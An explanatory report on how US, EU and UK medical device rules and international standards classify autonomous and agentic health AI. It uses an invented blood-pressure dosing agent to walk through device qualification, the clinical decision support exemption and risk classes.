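# How health AI safety and evaluation frameworks treat autonomous systems

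## Who writes the frameworks and what they mean by autonomy

Health AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to help diagnose, treat or look after patients. Before it reaches them, someone has to show that it is safe and that it works. A large body of laws, guidance, technical standards and accreditation rules, called frameworks here, sets out how. Most were written for a fixed program with one task, such as marking a suspicious spot on an X-ray, and a clinician who looks at the result and decides what to do. Some newer systems can order tests or change doses without waiting for that clinician. How well the older rules fit these systems depends partly on what the rules require and partly on whether anyone has to obey them.

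### Who publishes what, and who has to obey it

Regulators are public bodies with legal powers over products. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces medical device regulations. In the European Union, EU institutions write the law, national authorities enforce it, and independent organisations called notified bodies check all but the least risky devices before they go on sale.

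Only some of what these bodies publish is law. The FDA's powers over devices come from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The main European counterpart is the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. An EU regulation is binding in full and applies directly in every member state, according to EUR-Lex's *EU legal instruments*. The EU's AI Act is also a regulation, and it adds a second set of duties for AI it classes as high-risk. For AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, those duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The device industry had hoped for more than a delay, but MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reported in June 2026 that negotiators had left medical technologies under both the AI Act and device law.

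Guidance is a regulator's account of how it reads the law. The FDA describes its guidance as "current thinking" that binds neither the agency nor the public, and a company may take another approach if that approach satisfies the law. European guidance on devices comes mostly from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member states' representatives. According to the European Commission's *Guidance* page, this guidance has no legal force either. Following guidance is still easier, because a maker that takes another approach has to persuade reviewers that it is good enough.

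A discussion paper carries even less weight. On 18 August 2026 the FDA released one, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on AI that produces new text, images or other content, so that nobody can list its possible outputs in advance. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) counts 26 questions for the public in it. An unusually thorough disclaimer on the paper's web page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it describes. Yet it is in this paper that the FDA addresses AI agents directly. The agency asks whether multi-step action, the use of outside tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra checks, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative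 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA received more than 500 comments, RAPS's *GenAI* reported in November. The MHRA is still working on its approach too. At a Boston conference in October, officials from both agencies discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) bring experts together to write technical standards for worldwide use. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) does this in the US, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) in the UK. A typical standard is ISO 14971, which covers managing the risks of medical devices. Companies do not have to follow standards, with rare exceptions such as those for the symbols on labels. Under the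 MDCG's *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024), a manufacturer may devise its own technical solution if it can show that the result meets the law.

Standards get their weight from their legal effects. When the EU has requested a standard and cited it in its Official Journal, a product that follows the standard enjoys a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The MDCG points out that notified bodies must take relevant standards of this kind into account even if the manufacturer does not claim to follow them. Similarly, a company may declare that its device conforms to a standard listed in the FDA's database, *Recognized Consensus Standards*, to satisfy part of the agency's review.

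Standards that companies don't have to follow can still affect when a binding law applies. The European Commission calls the standards for the AI Act voluntary "but decisive for legal certainty". Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had until August 2025 to write them and missed the date. The Commission gave that as a reason for allowing more time before the Act's high-risk rules apply.

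Other bodies deal with health services rather than products. The World Health Organization (WHO) issues recommendations on health AI, largely for governments, but cannot enforce them. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments and technologies to use. The Joint Commission, a private non-profit organisation in the US, inspects hospitals and accredits those that meet its requirements. Accreditation is voluntary, but many hospitals use it to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, so losing it could cost them a great deal. None of the three can authorise a device, but they influence deployers, the hospitals, practices and other bodies that use AI systems.

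### The life of a device

Medical device law differs between the US, the EU and the UK, but a manufacturer takes a product through much the same six steps in each.

1. The maker states the intended purpose, which Americans call the "intended use": what the product does, and for whom. This decides whether device law applies at all. Software for the administrative support of a clinic, for example, falls outside the American definition of a device.
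2. The intended purpose helps to determine the risk class, the legal category that sets how much outside checking the product needs. The US has three, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk).
3. In the hazard analysis, the maker works through the ways in which the product could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, and adds controls such as an alarm or a dose limit.
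4. The maker gathers evidence, from laboratory tests up to clinical studies.
5. The regulator or notified body examines the file and grants or refuses authorisation.
6. Once the product is in use, the maker monitors it, reports harm to the authorities and asks again before making significant changes.

The amount of work in the middle steps varies widely. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most took the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. A Class III device generally needs premarket approval, for which the maker must develop clinical evidence. On either route, the FDA evaluates the device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. That expectation suits physical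 devices, such as hip implants, better than software. Congress loosened it in 2022 by letting makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes they may later make without a new application.

### An example agent

An invented product, the example agent, illustrates the rules. A company sells it to medical practices for patients with high blood pressure. The agent reads the patient's record and collects readings from a cuff at home. It messages the patient, for example to send a reminder to measure or ask about dizziness. It orders a blood test when one is due, since some blood-pressure drugs can affect the kidneys or potassium levels. It also changes the dose of one drug under a protocol signed by the practice's doctors, which sets the target pressure, the size of each dose step, the maximum dose and the test results that rule out an increase. Anything outside the protocol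 goes to a clinician.

Nobody approves the individual messages, tests or dose changes beforehand. The agent runs on a language model that the company pays an outside provider to use, and the provider updates the model on its own schedule.

### Who acts, and who can stop it

An autonomous system is one whose output affects care without a person approving it first. The example agent meets this definition, but fairly small design changes would mean it no longer did. The agent might face a case where a patient's readings have stayed too high for two weeks and the protocol allows a higher dose.

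- A system that advises shows a clinician the readings and the next step in the protocol. The clinician decides and writes the prescription.
- A system that acts after approval prepares the prescription but sends nothing until a clinician accepts it.
- A system that acts while a person watches sends the prescription, and a clinician who is following along can stop or reverse it.
- A system that acts alone sends the prescription with nobody following. A clinician may read the log next week, or only once something has gone wrong.

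A system is autonomous under this definition if it can act without a clinician's approval, even if a clinician is watching. The line belongs there because, when the clinician is distracted, a dose change that needs approval doesn't happen, while one that is only monitored does. The definition does not consider how carefully the clinician checks. If a doctor accepts forty prescriptions without reading them, the doctor has still approved them and the system is not autonomous, even if that approval does little to protect patients.

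One product can be in several of these places at once. The example agent's maker could let it send reminders on its own but require approval before every dose change. It therefore makes more sense to assess autonomy for each action than for the whole product.

Messages to patients are hard to classify. If the agent tells a patient to take two tablets instead of one, the patient carries out the change and has, in a sense, agreed to it. But if a patient's compliance counted as approval, hardly any software that talks to patients would be autonomous, and patients are badly placed to check what it tells them. Arnold & Porter note that this is why the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry greater risk. The agency also suggests that informing and directing may be two ends of a continuum, since a conversation can open with general information and grow more directive. Its discussion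 paper has a formal scale from plain information to fully autonomous action, and other bodies have their own scales.

### What makes a system an agent

Autonomous devices are older than language models. Some insulin pumps have adjusted their own delivery for years, using one main signal, the glucose level, to control one output within set limits. An AI agent is a system, usually with a language model at its core, that plans and carries out several steps with software tools to reach a goal. A system can be autonomous without being an agent, like the pump. It can also be an agent without being autonomous, as the example agent would be if it waited for a signature at every step.

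A patient can write anything to the example agent, including that his tablets ran out a week ago or that his chest hurts, and the same message may get different replies. Engineers cannot test the agent on every message a patient might send, the way they can test a pump across the whole range of glucose values.

An agent also works in sequence, so an early mistake can affect later steps. If the example agent mistakes last year's kidney result for this month's, it may skip the blood test and then raise the dose based on the outdated result. Its tools (the test-ordering system, the messaging service and the prescribing software) allow a misreading to lead to a changed dose. Its memory lets it detect a trend over several weeks, but can also preserve a wrong note for that long. In the agents that TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025) describes, the language model also handles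 errors and recognises when a task is complete, so it may have to detect its own mistakes. Oscar Freyer and colleagues at that university argue that device rules in the US and Europe are poorly suited to such systems because legislators wrote them for static, narrow products under human oversight.

A foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which other companies build products, is not yet an agent. According to *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the model supplies abilities such as understanding language or interpreting images, and the agent organises those abilities into a workflow with a goal. This means that a company other than the maker can change the example agent's most important component. The FDA has asked for comments on how makers should detect and evaluate such changes.

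For their review, Fan and colleagues counted a system as an agent if it pursued a goal over several steps and had at least one working mechanism, such as planning, tool use, memory or revision after feedback. They judged each system by what it did and ignored its label, because they had found that researchers used these labels inconsistently. Their provisional set contained 557 studies.

### No shared meaning of "agentic"

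People who build and use these systems do not agree on what the word means either. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the US between August and December 2025: developers, people who fit AI into clinical work, and clinicians who use it. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and began with the participant's own definition of "agentic AI". The researchers used grounded theory, which builds categories from the transcripts instead of testing a hypothesis fixed beforehand, and stopped recruiting when further interviews produced no substantively new categories.

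The participants shared no definition of agency. Developers spoke of planning, memory, tools and breaking a problem into parts. Clinicians and people who bring AI into clinics meant something much more limited, which one participant described as "automating a workflow with concrete steps". Some participants treated agency as a matter of degree. Others would not apply the word to nearly all products now in use because most do only one task, and a professor of medicine called it "kind of a buzzword".

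Nearly all the participants agreed that humans oversaw the systems they knew. One described current systems as "0% autonomous". The researchers go further and conclude that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings. That is too strong, because in 2018 the FDA authorised software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the images. The participants were probably thinking of language models, so their answers are better evidence about those than about clinical AI in general.

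Most of the 20 interview participants came from academic medical centres, technology companies or research institutions. The participant list describes only two as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, and regulators and patients were poorly represented. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common each definition is, but they do show that people in the same field use the word to mean different things.

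Writing rules is difficult because a developer may call a product "agentic" while the clinic that bought it considers it an ordinary workflow tool. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues want regulators to make companies disclose both the level of autonomy they designed a system for and the level they advertise. The maker of the example agent would need separate entries for the messages, the blood tests and the dose changes, rather than one for the whole system.

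## Which health AI counts as a medical device

If a product falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, its maker needs no authorisation under device law and has none of the duties that come with it, such as hazard analysis and reporting harm. Whether a product meets the definition depends mainly on its intended purpose, and little on how dangerous a mistake would be. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), the risk of harm affects a device's risk class but is not a criterion for whether software is a device.

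### The American exemption for decision support

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Read literally, this definition covers a lot of hospital software. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software function from it. The excluded functions listed by the Congressional Research Service are administrative support, electronic patient records, the transfer and display of data, and encouragement of a healthy lifestyle unrelated to any disease.

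Congress also exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a clinician decide what to do for a patient. To qualify, a function must meet all four criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
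2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA acknowledges a continuum between "information" and a "pattern". A single blood-pressure result from a legally marketed cuff is information, while continuous glucose monitor readings and hourly oxygen measurements are patterns. The example agent's home readings lie somewhere between. One FDA example is software that uses daily heart rate, oxygen and blood-pressure readings to predict whether a heart-failure patient will need hospital care. The FDA calls this software a device because it fails the third or fourth criterion, but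 the agency does not mention the first. Since it tells readers to assume that an example meets any criterion it does not mention, daily readings are probably information.

A note telling doctors to check the result is not enough to meet the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that makers describe the software's inputs, method and validation in plain language, and point out any data missing for the particular patient. One of its examples is software that produces a ranked list of depression treatments from a database of clinical studies. The software is meant for clinicians making non-urgent decisions, but it is still a device because they cannot read the full studies or see which ones best matched the patient.

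### Why software that acts does not qualify

The exemption assumes that a clinician receives a recommendation and then decides independently whether to follow it. The example agent raises a dose without recommending the change to anyone. The FDA interprets the third criterion as excluding software intended to replace or direct a professional's judgement, so the agent fails it by making the decision itself. The agent also fails the fourth criterion, because nobody reviews the basis for the change before it takes effect.

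Software that fails the criteria cannot use this exemption, but it is not automatically a device. The general definition still applies, and it depends on whether the maker intends a medical use. The maker of an agent that adjusts blood-pressure drugs clearly intends one.

Software that advises patients does not qualify for the exemption, which covers only recommendations to professionals. The FDA considers functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers to be devices. One of its examples is a calculator that works out a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal. For some of these functions, however, the agency uses "enforcement discretion", which means it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The product is still legally a device, but its maker can sell it without clearance for as long as the policy lasts.

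### What the January 2026 revision changed

The FDA published an earlier final version of this guidance in 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee argued that the 2022 version added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. The National Law Review reported that the agency replaced it on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment. The FDA reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. The law firm Cooley calls the updates "incremental" in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

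The most useful change for makers is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements on software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. The agency still thinks that a specific treatment output fails the third criterion. Under the 2022 version, this gave a maker with one sensible answer a reason to add others. Now a tool may, for instance, suggest one particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider. It may also estimate a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke, but not the risk within the next 24 hours, because a doctor facing an emergency has too little time to check the reasoning.

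The FDA's new policy offers almost no benefit to autonomous systems, because the FDA's examples leave the decision with a clinician. The example agent might benefit if it only showed a doctor the next step in the protocol, but it would not if it had permission to send the prescription.

The rule therefore gives makers a reason to keep a clinician in the process, which is reasonable if the clinician checks the software's suggestions. But the fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a product stays exempt even if doctors approve its suggestions without reading them. The FDA considers the level of automation and the risk of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. It also suggests that some developers test whether users can follow the software's reasoning. Neither measure tracks how clinicians use the product in a busy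 practice a year later.

### Intended purpose in Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no comparable exemption. It covers software that the manufacturer intends for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease. Authorities establish the intended purpose from the label, instructions, sales material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. The Medical Device Coordination Group uses five steps to decide whether software is covered.

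1. Is the product software, in the sense of instructions that turn input data into output data?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, or does it drive or influence one? If so, device law already covers it.
3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, communicate or simply search?
4. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients, as opposed to, say, compiling population statistics?
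5. Does it have a medical purpose of its own?

For software that recommends a treatment for a particular patient, the answer at the third, fourth and fifth steps is yes, even if a doctor reviews every recommendation. So in the EU, the example agent counts as a medical device whether it only advises or acts alone.

Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. The British definition of a medical device also depends on the purpose that the maker states in labelling, instructions and promotional material. On 29 July 2026 the regulator, the MHRA, explained in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) how it applies this definition to software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. The document's nine worked examples are useful well beyond note-taking software.

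Under this MHRA guidance, software that only transcribes or summarises a consultation, or drafts a letter for a clinician to check, is not a device, but software that suggests diagnoses is. In one example, an agent saves its notes to the patient's record without review, then works out which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them without a clinician's confirmation. The MHRA classes this agent as a device because it makes decisions that a clinician would otherwise make or oversee. None of the examples in the FDA's decision-support guidance is as close to an AI agent as this one.

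*RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, from the Royal College of Physicians, criticises where the MHRA drew the line. The college points out that NHS guidance previously required suppliers of these tools to register them as Class I devices before joining an approved list. It also argues that a summary is more than a record, since the software selects what is important enough to include. That is a fair point, because a doctor reading the summary later may never learn about a symptom it omits. But the same argument would make most software that condenses medical records a medical device. The EU may take a different view from Britain. The law firm Bristows suggests in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology (AI scribes)* that the EU's position on these products is still uncertain.

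### The example agent, function by function

If the example agent also booked appointments, the rules would probably classify its functions as follows. Only some entries are based on an official example, and the others are inferences from the definitions.

| Function | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a routine appointment | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
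| Sending a fixed reminder to take a reading | Probably not a device, or not enforced | Not a device on its own | Probably not a device |
| Asking about dizziness to decide on treatment | Device | Device | Device |
| Ordering a test on dates the practice has fixed | Unclear | Probably not a device | Unclear |
| Deciding that a patient needs a test and ordering it | Device | Device | Device |
| Changing a dose | Device | Device | Device |

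Scheduling appointments is easy to classify, because US law exempts administrative support and EU guidance puts scheduling and ordinary messaging outside device law. But if the agent asks about dizziness and uses the answer to decide whether to raise a dose, the question is part of the treatment function, even though it is sent through the same messaging service.

Ordering tests is harder to classify. Suppose the practice has decided that everyone on a certain drug gets a kidney test every six months, and the agent places the order on the due date. The agent is doing little more than following a schedule. The EU's guidance treats ordering tests as a normal function of laboratory information systems, which are not devices in themselves, but it counts a module as a device if the module assesses how critical the tests are and reorders them using patient data. In the US, software that reminds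 a clinician about a diabetes test can be exempt, but this agent places the order itself, so its maker would have to argue that this was administrative support. That argument fails once the agent decides from the record that a particular patient needs a test now, a case that the MHRA's example in Britain covers almost exactly.

Software that changes a patient's dose counts as a medical device everywhere. The EU's guidance counts drug planning systems that calculate a dose among devices, and an agent that also applies the new dose does more. The nearest American precedent is UpDoc, software for managing type 2 diabetes medication. The FDA cleared it in December 2025. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, UpDoc carries out a treatment plan that a health care provider specifies. Patients give it their data by voice or chat and receive new instructions. Its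 maker took it through device review, and a maker of the example agent should expect to do the same.

### What happens to the other functions

In the US, when only some of a product's functions are device functions, the FDA reviews those and not the rest. It may still assess how the other functions affect the device functions. For the example agent, it could ask what happens to a dose decision if the messaging service loses a patient's report of dizziness.

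The EU's guidance divides software into modules. Device law applies to a module with a medical purpose but not to a billing module. The manufacturer must mark the boundaries and tell users which parts carry the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU law. But the manufacturer should not leave a non-medical function out of the intended purpose if the medical function needs it to work. The guidance mentions scheduling and communications as possible cases. The example agent gets some of the facts for its dose decisions from messages, so at least that part of the messaging would be assessed with the dosing. In Britain, the MHRA wants manufacturers to consider each function in its own context and to check again whether device law applies each time they change the product.

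These rules suit a conventional program, in which the appointment book and the dose calculator are separate code. In an agent, one language model may operate both and choose between them during a conversation. A maker can still separate the tools, for example by giving the booking tool no access to the prescribing software. But the model has to interpret the patient's message before it picks a tool, and a mistake there can affect either function, so the maker probably cannot leave that shared step out of the device.

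A product sold only for administration can still serve a medical purpose. Suppose a patient tells a scheduling agent that he feels dizzy and would like to see a doctor. Offering him the next free slot is scheduling, but giving him tomorrow's slot because he is dizzy is triage (sorting patients by urgency), which is a medical purpose even if the calendar entry looks the same.

A language model in a scheduling agent can start weighing symptoms simply because a message contains them, even if nobody designed the agent to do triage. The MHRA accepts that generative AI sometimes performs outside its intended purpose, but considers that unintended outputs do not in themselves create a new intended purpose. On that view, the agent would legally remain a scheduling agent. The MHRA expects manufacturers to prevent such behaviour through design, but this expectation has little effect on a company whose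 product is not a medical device, and the guidance leaves such products to others.

### Assistants whose makers disclaim a medical purpose

The test is harder to apply to general-purpose assistants, because people use them for medical questions whatever the maker intends. OpenAI came close to endorsing that use on 7 January 2026, when it announced ChatGPT Health. The service can connect to medical records, wearables and wellness apps, and helps users analyse test results and prepare for appointments, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026). OpenAI said in its announcement that the service was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Generative AI had until then largely escaped FDA oversight, according to McCarty's *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* (2026).

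In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (May 2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the disclaimer should not keep the chatbot from counting as a medical device. The FDA judges a manufacturer's objective intent and can infer it from any relevant source, including the product's design, how it is distributed and what the maker knows about how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbot about their health. Martin and Peile add that if the company has not built in safeguards against diagnostic use, that is a design choice and therefore evidence of intent. They described the product as still unregulated at the time of publication.

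The law firm Mintz had reached a different conclusion about chatbots three years earlier. Under its reading of the FDA's rule on intended use, an unapproved medical purpose generally doesn't become an intended use just because the company knows people use its product that way. The company would have to promote or encourage that use somehow (Mintz, 2023).

Mintz has the better argument about ordinary chatbots. Almost any general tool lacks safeguards against some use, so a missing safeguard is weak evidence of what the maker intended. But OpenAI connected ChatGPT Health to medical records and advertised help with test results. Those choices about the product's purpose make a stronger case that it is a device than missing safeguards do, especially as the FDA treats recommendations to patients as a device function. Whether explaining a test result counts as a recommendation probably depends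 on the reply. "Stop taking the tablet" is clearly a recommendation, while "your potassium is slightly high" is information.

A single conversation can drift from the first to the second, but the maker has to state the intended purpose before any conversation starts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA, in its August 2026 discussion paper, considers judging such tools on realistic conversations and says that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper leaves open which generative AI functions are devices. The FDA notes in the paper that some agentic systems may not be.

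### Does intended purpose still work?

The best defence of the existing test is that regulators can judge a product by what it does, even if its maker describes it differently. The MHRA gives the example of a note-taking product with an "insights" button. The maker describes the product as a summariser and warns users that the insights do not replace diagnosis. The MHRA still considers it a device, because the button suggests diagnoses and treatments and the sales material advertises this feature. The agency does not accept a disclaimer if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. It also wants makers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation.

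This defence holds for the example agent. Its maker cannot plausibly deny that software that changes doses under a medical protocol is intended for treatment, because the function is built in and no practice would buy the product without it. The defence also holds for most agents that companies design for clinical work.

It holds less well for medical abilities that nobody built as a feature. In the "insights" example, the MHRA could point to a button and a sales pitch, but a general assistant may have neither. If a patient gives one access to her health records and email, it could track her readings, advise her on doses and write to the practice for a new prescription. That is much of what the example agent does, and the assistant could do it even if its maker had never mentioned blood pressure.

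Regulators sometimes give more weight to a maker's claims about a product than to what the product does. The MHRA describes two products that both only summarise a consultation, but it counts one as a medical device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". There are good reasons to hold companies to their claims, since buyers rely on them. But the example supports the Royal College of Physicians' complaint that marketing can decide how the law treats two similar tools. If a product's medical function is not too obvious, its maker can keep it out of device law by wording the marketing cautiously, without changing the software.

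Enforcement is a separate weakness in the US. Even if Martin and Peile are right about the law, the FDA has to enforce it, and they wrote because the FDA had not.

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wants the definition updated to make clearer when software counts as a device, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It is difficult to choose a test to replace intended purpose. A test based on what software can do would cover the assistants, but it would also cover nearly every general-purpose language model, since they can discuss a blood-pressure reading. A narrower test could count a product as medical when its maker adds something that mainly serves medical use, such as a connection to health records. ChatGPT Health would probably meet that test, but ordinary ChatGPT would not, even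 when a patient pastes the same records into it.

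## How autonomy affects a device's risk class

A medical device's risk class determines how much outside checking it needs before sale. Some schemes put software that changes doses on its own in a higher class than software that only suggests the change to a doctor. Others put both in the same class because they consider how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone, regardless of who makes it.

To compare the schemes, suppose the maker of the example agent sells its dosing function in two versions. The advising version shows a clinician the next step in the protocol, and the clinician decides whether to prescribe it. The autonomous version sends the prescription itself.

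### The international grid

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators that includes the FDA, published the best-known scheme for classifying medical software by risk. It has four categories, from I (lowest risk) to IV (highest). The category depends on the patient's condition and on how much the software's information matters to decisions about care.

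| Patient's condition | Informs care | Drives care | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Software informs care if it offers options or background that nobody needs to act on soon. It drives care if it aids a diagnosis or treatment, or helps sort patients by urgency. It treats or diagnoses if its output leads to action immediately or soon, for instance through a connected device or a drug.

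High blood pressure usually progresses slowly, but years of poor control can permanently damage the heart and kidneys, so it probably belongs in the "serious" row. In that row, the advising version is Category II because it drives care, and the autonomous version is Category III because it treats the patient.

The increase across the columns reflects how directly a result leads to treatment, which is slightly different from autonomy. Software that detects a stroke on a scan belongs in the right-hand column if its result leads straight to treatment, whether a doctor or a machine starts that treatment. The IMDRF's definitions of serious and non-serious conditions also refer to a user's ability to detect erroneous recommendations, but nobody sees the autonomous version's recommendation before it takes effect.

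The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, objected to this gap when the FDA proposed to keep using the grid for machine learning. According to the AMA's *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes*, the grid leaves out whether people can intervene when a fully autonomous system is in use.

In 2025, the IMDRF published *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*. It advises makers on how to describe a product's purpose, users, inputs, outputs and place in care, and how to identify its risks from that description. This helps with agents because makers have to describe where the output goes, which reveals if no clinician approves it. But the document doesn't assign risk categories, so the description doesn't change an agent's category.

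### Europe's Rule 11 and Rule 22

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. The class rises to IIb if such a decision may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it may cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in Class IIa, or IIb if changes in a vital sign could mean immediate danger. All other software is in Class I.

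Rule 11 does not specify who makes the decision. Too high a dose of a blood-pressure drug can make a patient faint and break a hip whether a doctor or the agent chose the dose, so Class IIb is plausible for both versions. Class III is also arguable, since some dosing errors kill people and the rule's phrase "may cause" sets no minimum probability.

Official guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group includes a table that matches the IMDRF's categories to European risk classes. For a serious condition, the table puts software that drives care in Class IIa and software that treats in Class IIb. A manufacturer who relies on the table would therefore put the autonomous version of a device one class higher, although the text of Rule 11 gives no reason to.

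Rule 22 is much closer to a rule about autonomy. It puts a therapeutic device in Class III if its built-in diagnostic function significantly determines how the device manages the patient. The regulation's examples are automated external defibrillators, which detect a dangerous heart rhythm before delivering a shock, and closed-loop systems, which measure the patient and adjust treatment automatically in response.

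The coordination group's guidance illustrates the effect with software for cognitive therapy. If a specialist chooses the therapy using the software's output, the software is in Class IIa. If the software instead chooses the next treatment itself, using its own diagnostic feedback, it is in Class III, two classes higher.

It is unclear whether Rule 22 covers the example agent. The agent reads the patient's blood pressure, changes the dose and reads the pressure again, which is a closed loop in the ordinary sense. But the rule applies to devices that themselves support, modify, replace or restore a biological function. The maker could argue that the drug does this and the agent only sends a prescription. A notified body could reply that therapy software counts as such a device even though it delivers only words.

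The maker's argument is probably the better one, because a pharmacist and the patient must both act before the prescription can affect the body. The argument would fail if the agent controlled an infusion pump. When several rules apply, the device falls under the strictest, so the agent would be in Class III if Rule 22 applied, even if Rule 11 alone would put it in a lower class.

### A scale that measures only autonomy

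IEC TR 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report on medical electrical equipment such as surgical robots, describes degrees of autonomy but does not rank them by risk. It divides a clinical task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and executing it. The degree of autonomy depends on how these functions are divided between the operator and the machine, and ranges from full manual control to full autonomy.

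The advising version of the agent monitors the patient and generates an option, and the clinician selects and executes. The autonomous version performs all four functions, although the practice's doctors narrowed the options in advance when they signed the protocol. The autonomous version is therefore at or near the top of the scale.

A high degree of autonomy does not necessarily mean high risk. An agent that sends reminders to take a reading could perform all four functions and rarely hurt anyone. The report gives makers terms to describe this difference, but it is guidance, not a set of requirements, and it does not assign products to risk classes. It applies to pure software only by analogy.

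### The FDA's two axes

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 describes risk along two axes, and risk rises along both. One axis is what the software does and how independently it does it, and the other is the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

The paper is not binding, and the grid is only a proposal. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA intends to use the feedback to develop guidance, which could take years. According to Covington, the FDA released an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came years later. In the meantime, policy emerged from decisions on individual products.

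The axis for activity has four steps, as Lenz lists them:

1. Non-directive information, such as a score for a patient's risk of a future heart attack.
2. Information that directs action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care.
3. Action under a clinician's supervision.
4. Fully autonomous action.

The other axis runs from limited to severe consequences. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, gives several of the paper's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high, as is advising someone on adjusting long-acting insulin, even though the software only provides information in both cases.

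Two further examples have the same degree of autonomy. One system prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, and the other starts a set of orders for clot-dissolving drugs in a stroke. The FDA rates the antibiotic system as lower risk. An unnecessary or unsuitable antibiotic can cause an allergic reaction, but a clot-dissolving drug can quickly kill a patient whose stroke is caused by bleeding.

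The examples show that a fully autonomous product need not be at the top of the grid, and that a product can rank high without full autonomy. Using a language model does not determine the ranking either. The FDA's approach in 2024 was slightly different. According to Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, the agency recommended that makers consider whether generative AI would raise a device's risk class.

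#### Placing a function on the grid

Whether an output informs or directs depends on its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". For example, "people with readings like yours usually move to 10 milligrams" is phrased as a statement of fact but is directive in practice.

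The step for supervised action is harder to interpret because it could include both a system that waits for a clinician's approval and one that acts while a clinician watches. Only the second is autonomous. For the example agent, whether it waits for approval matters more than whether its maker calls the arrangement supervision.

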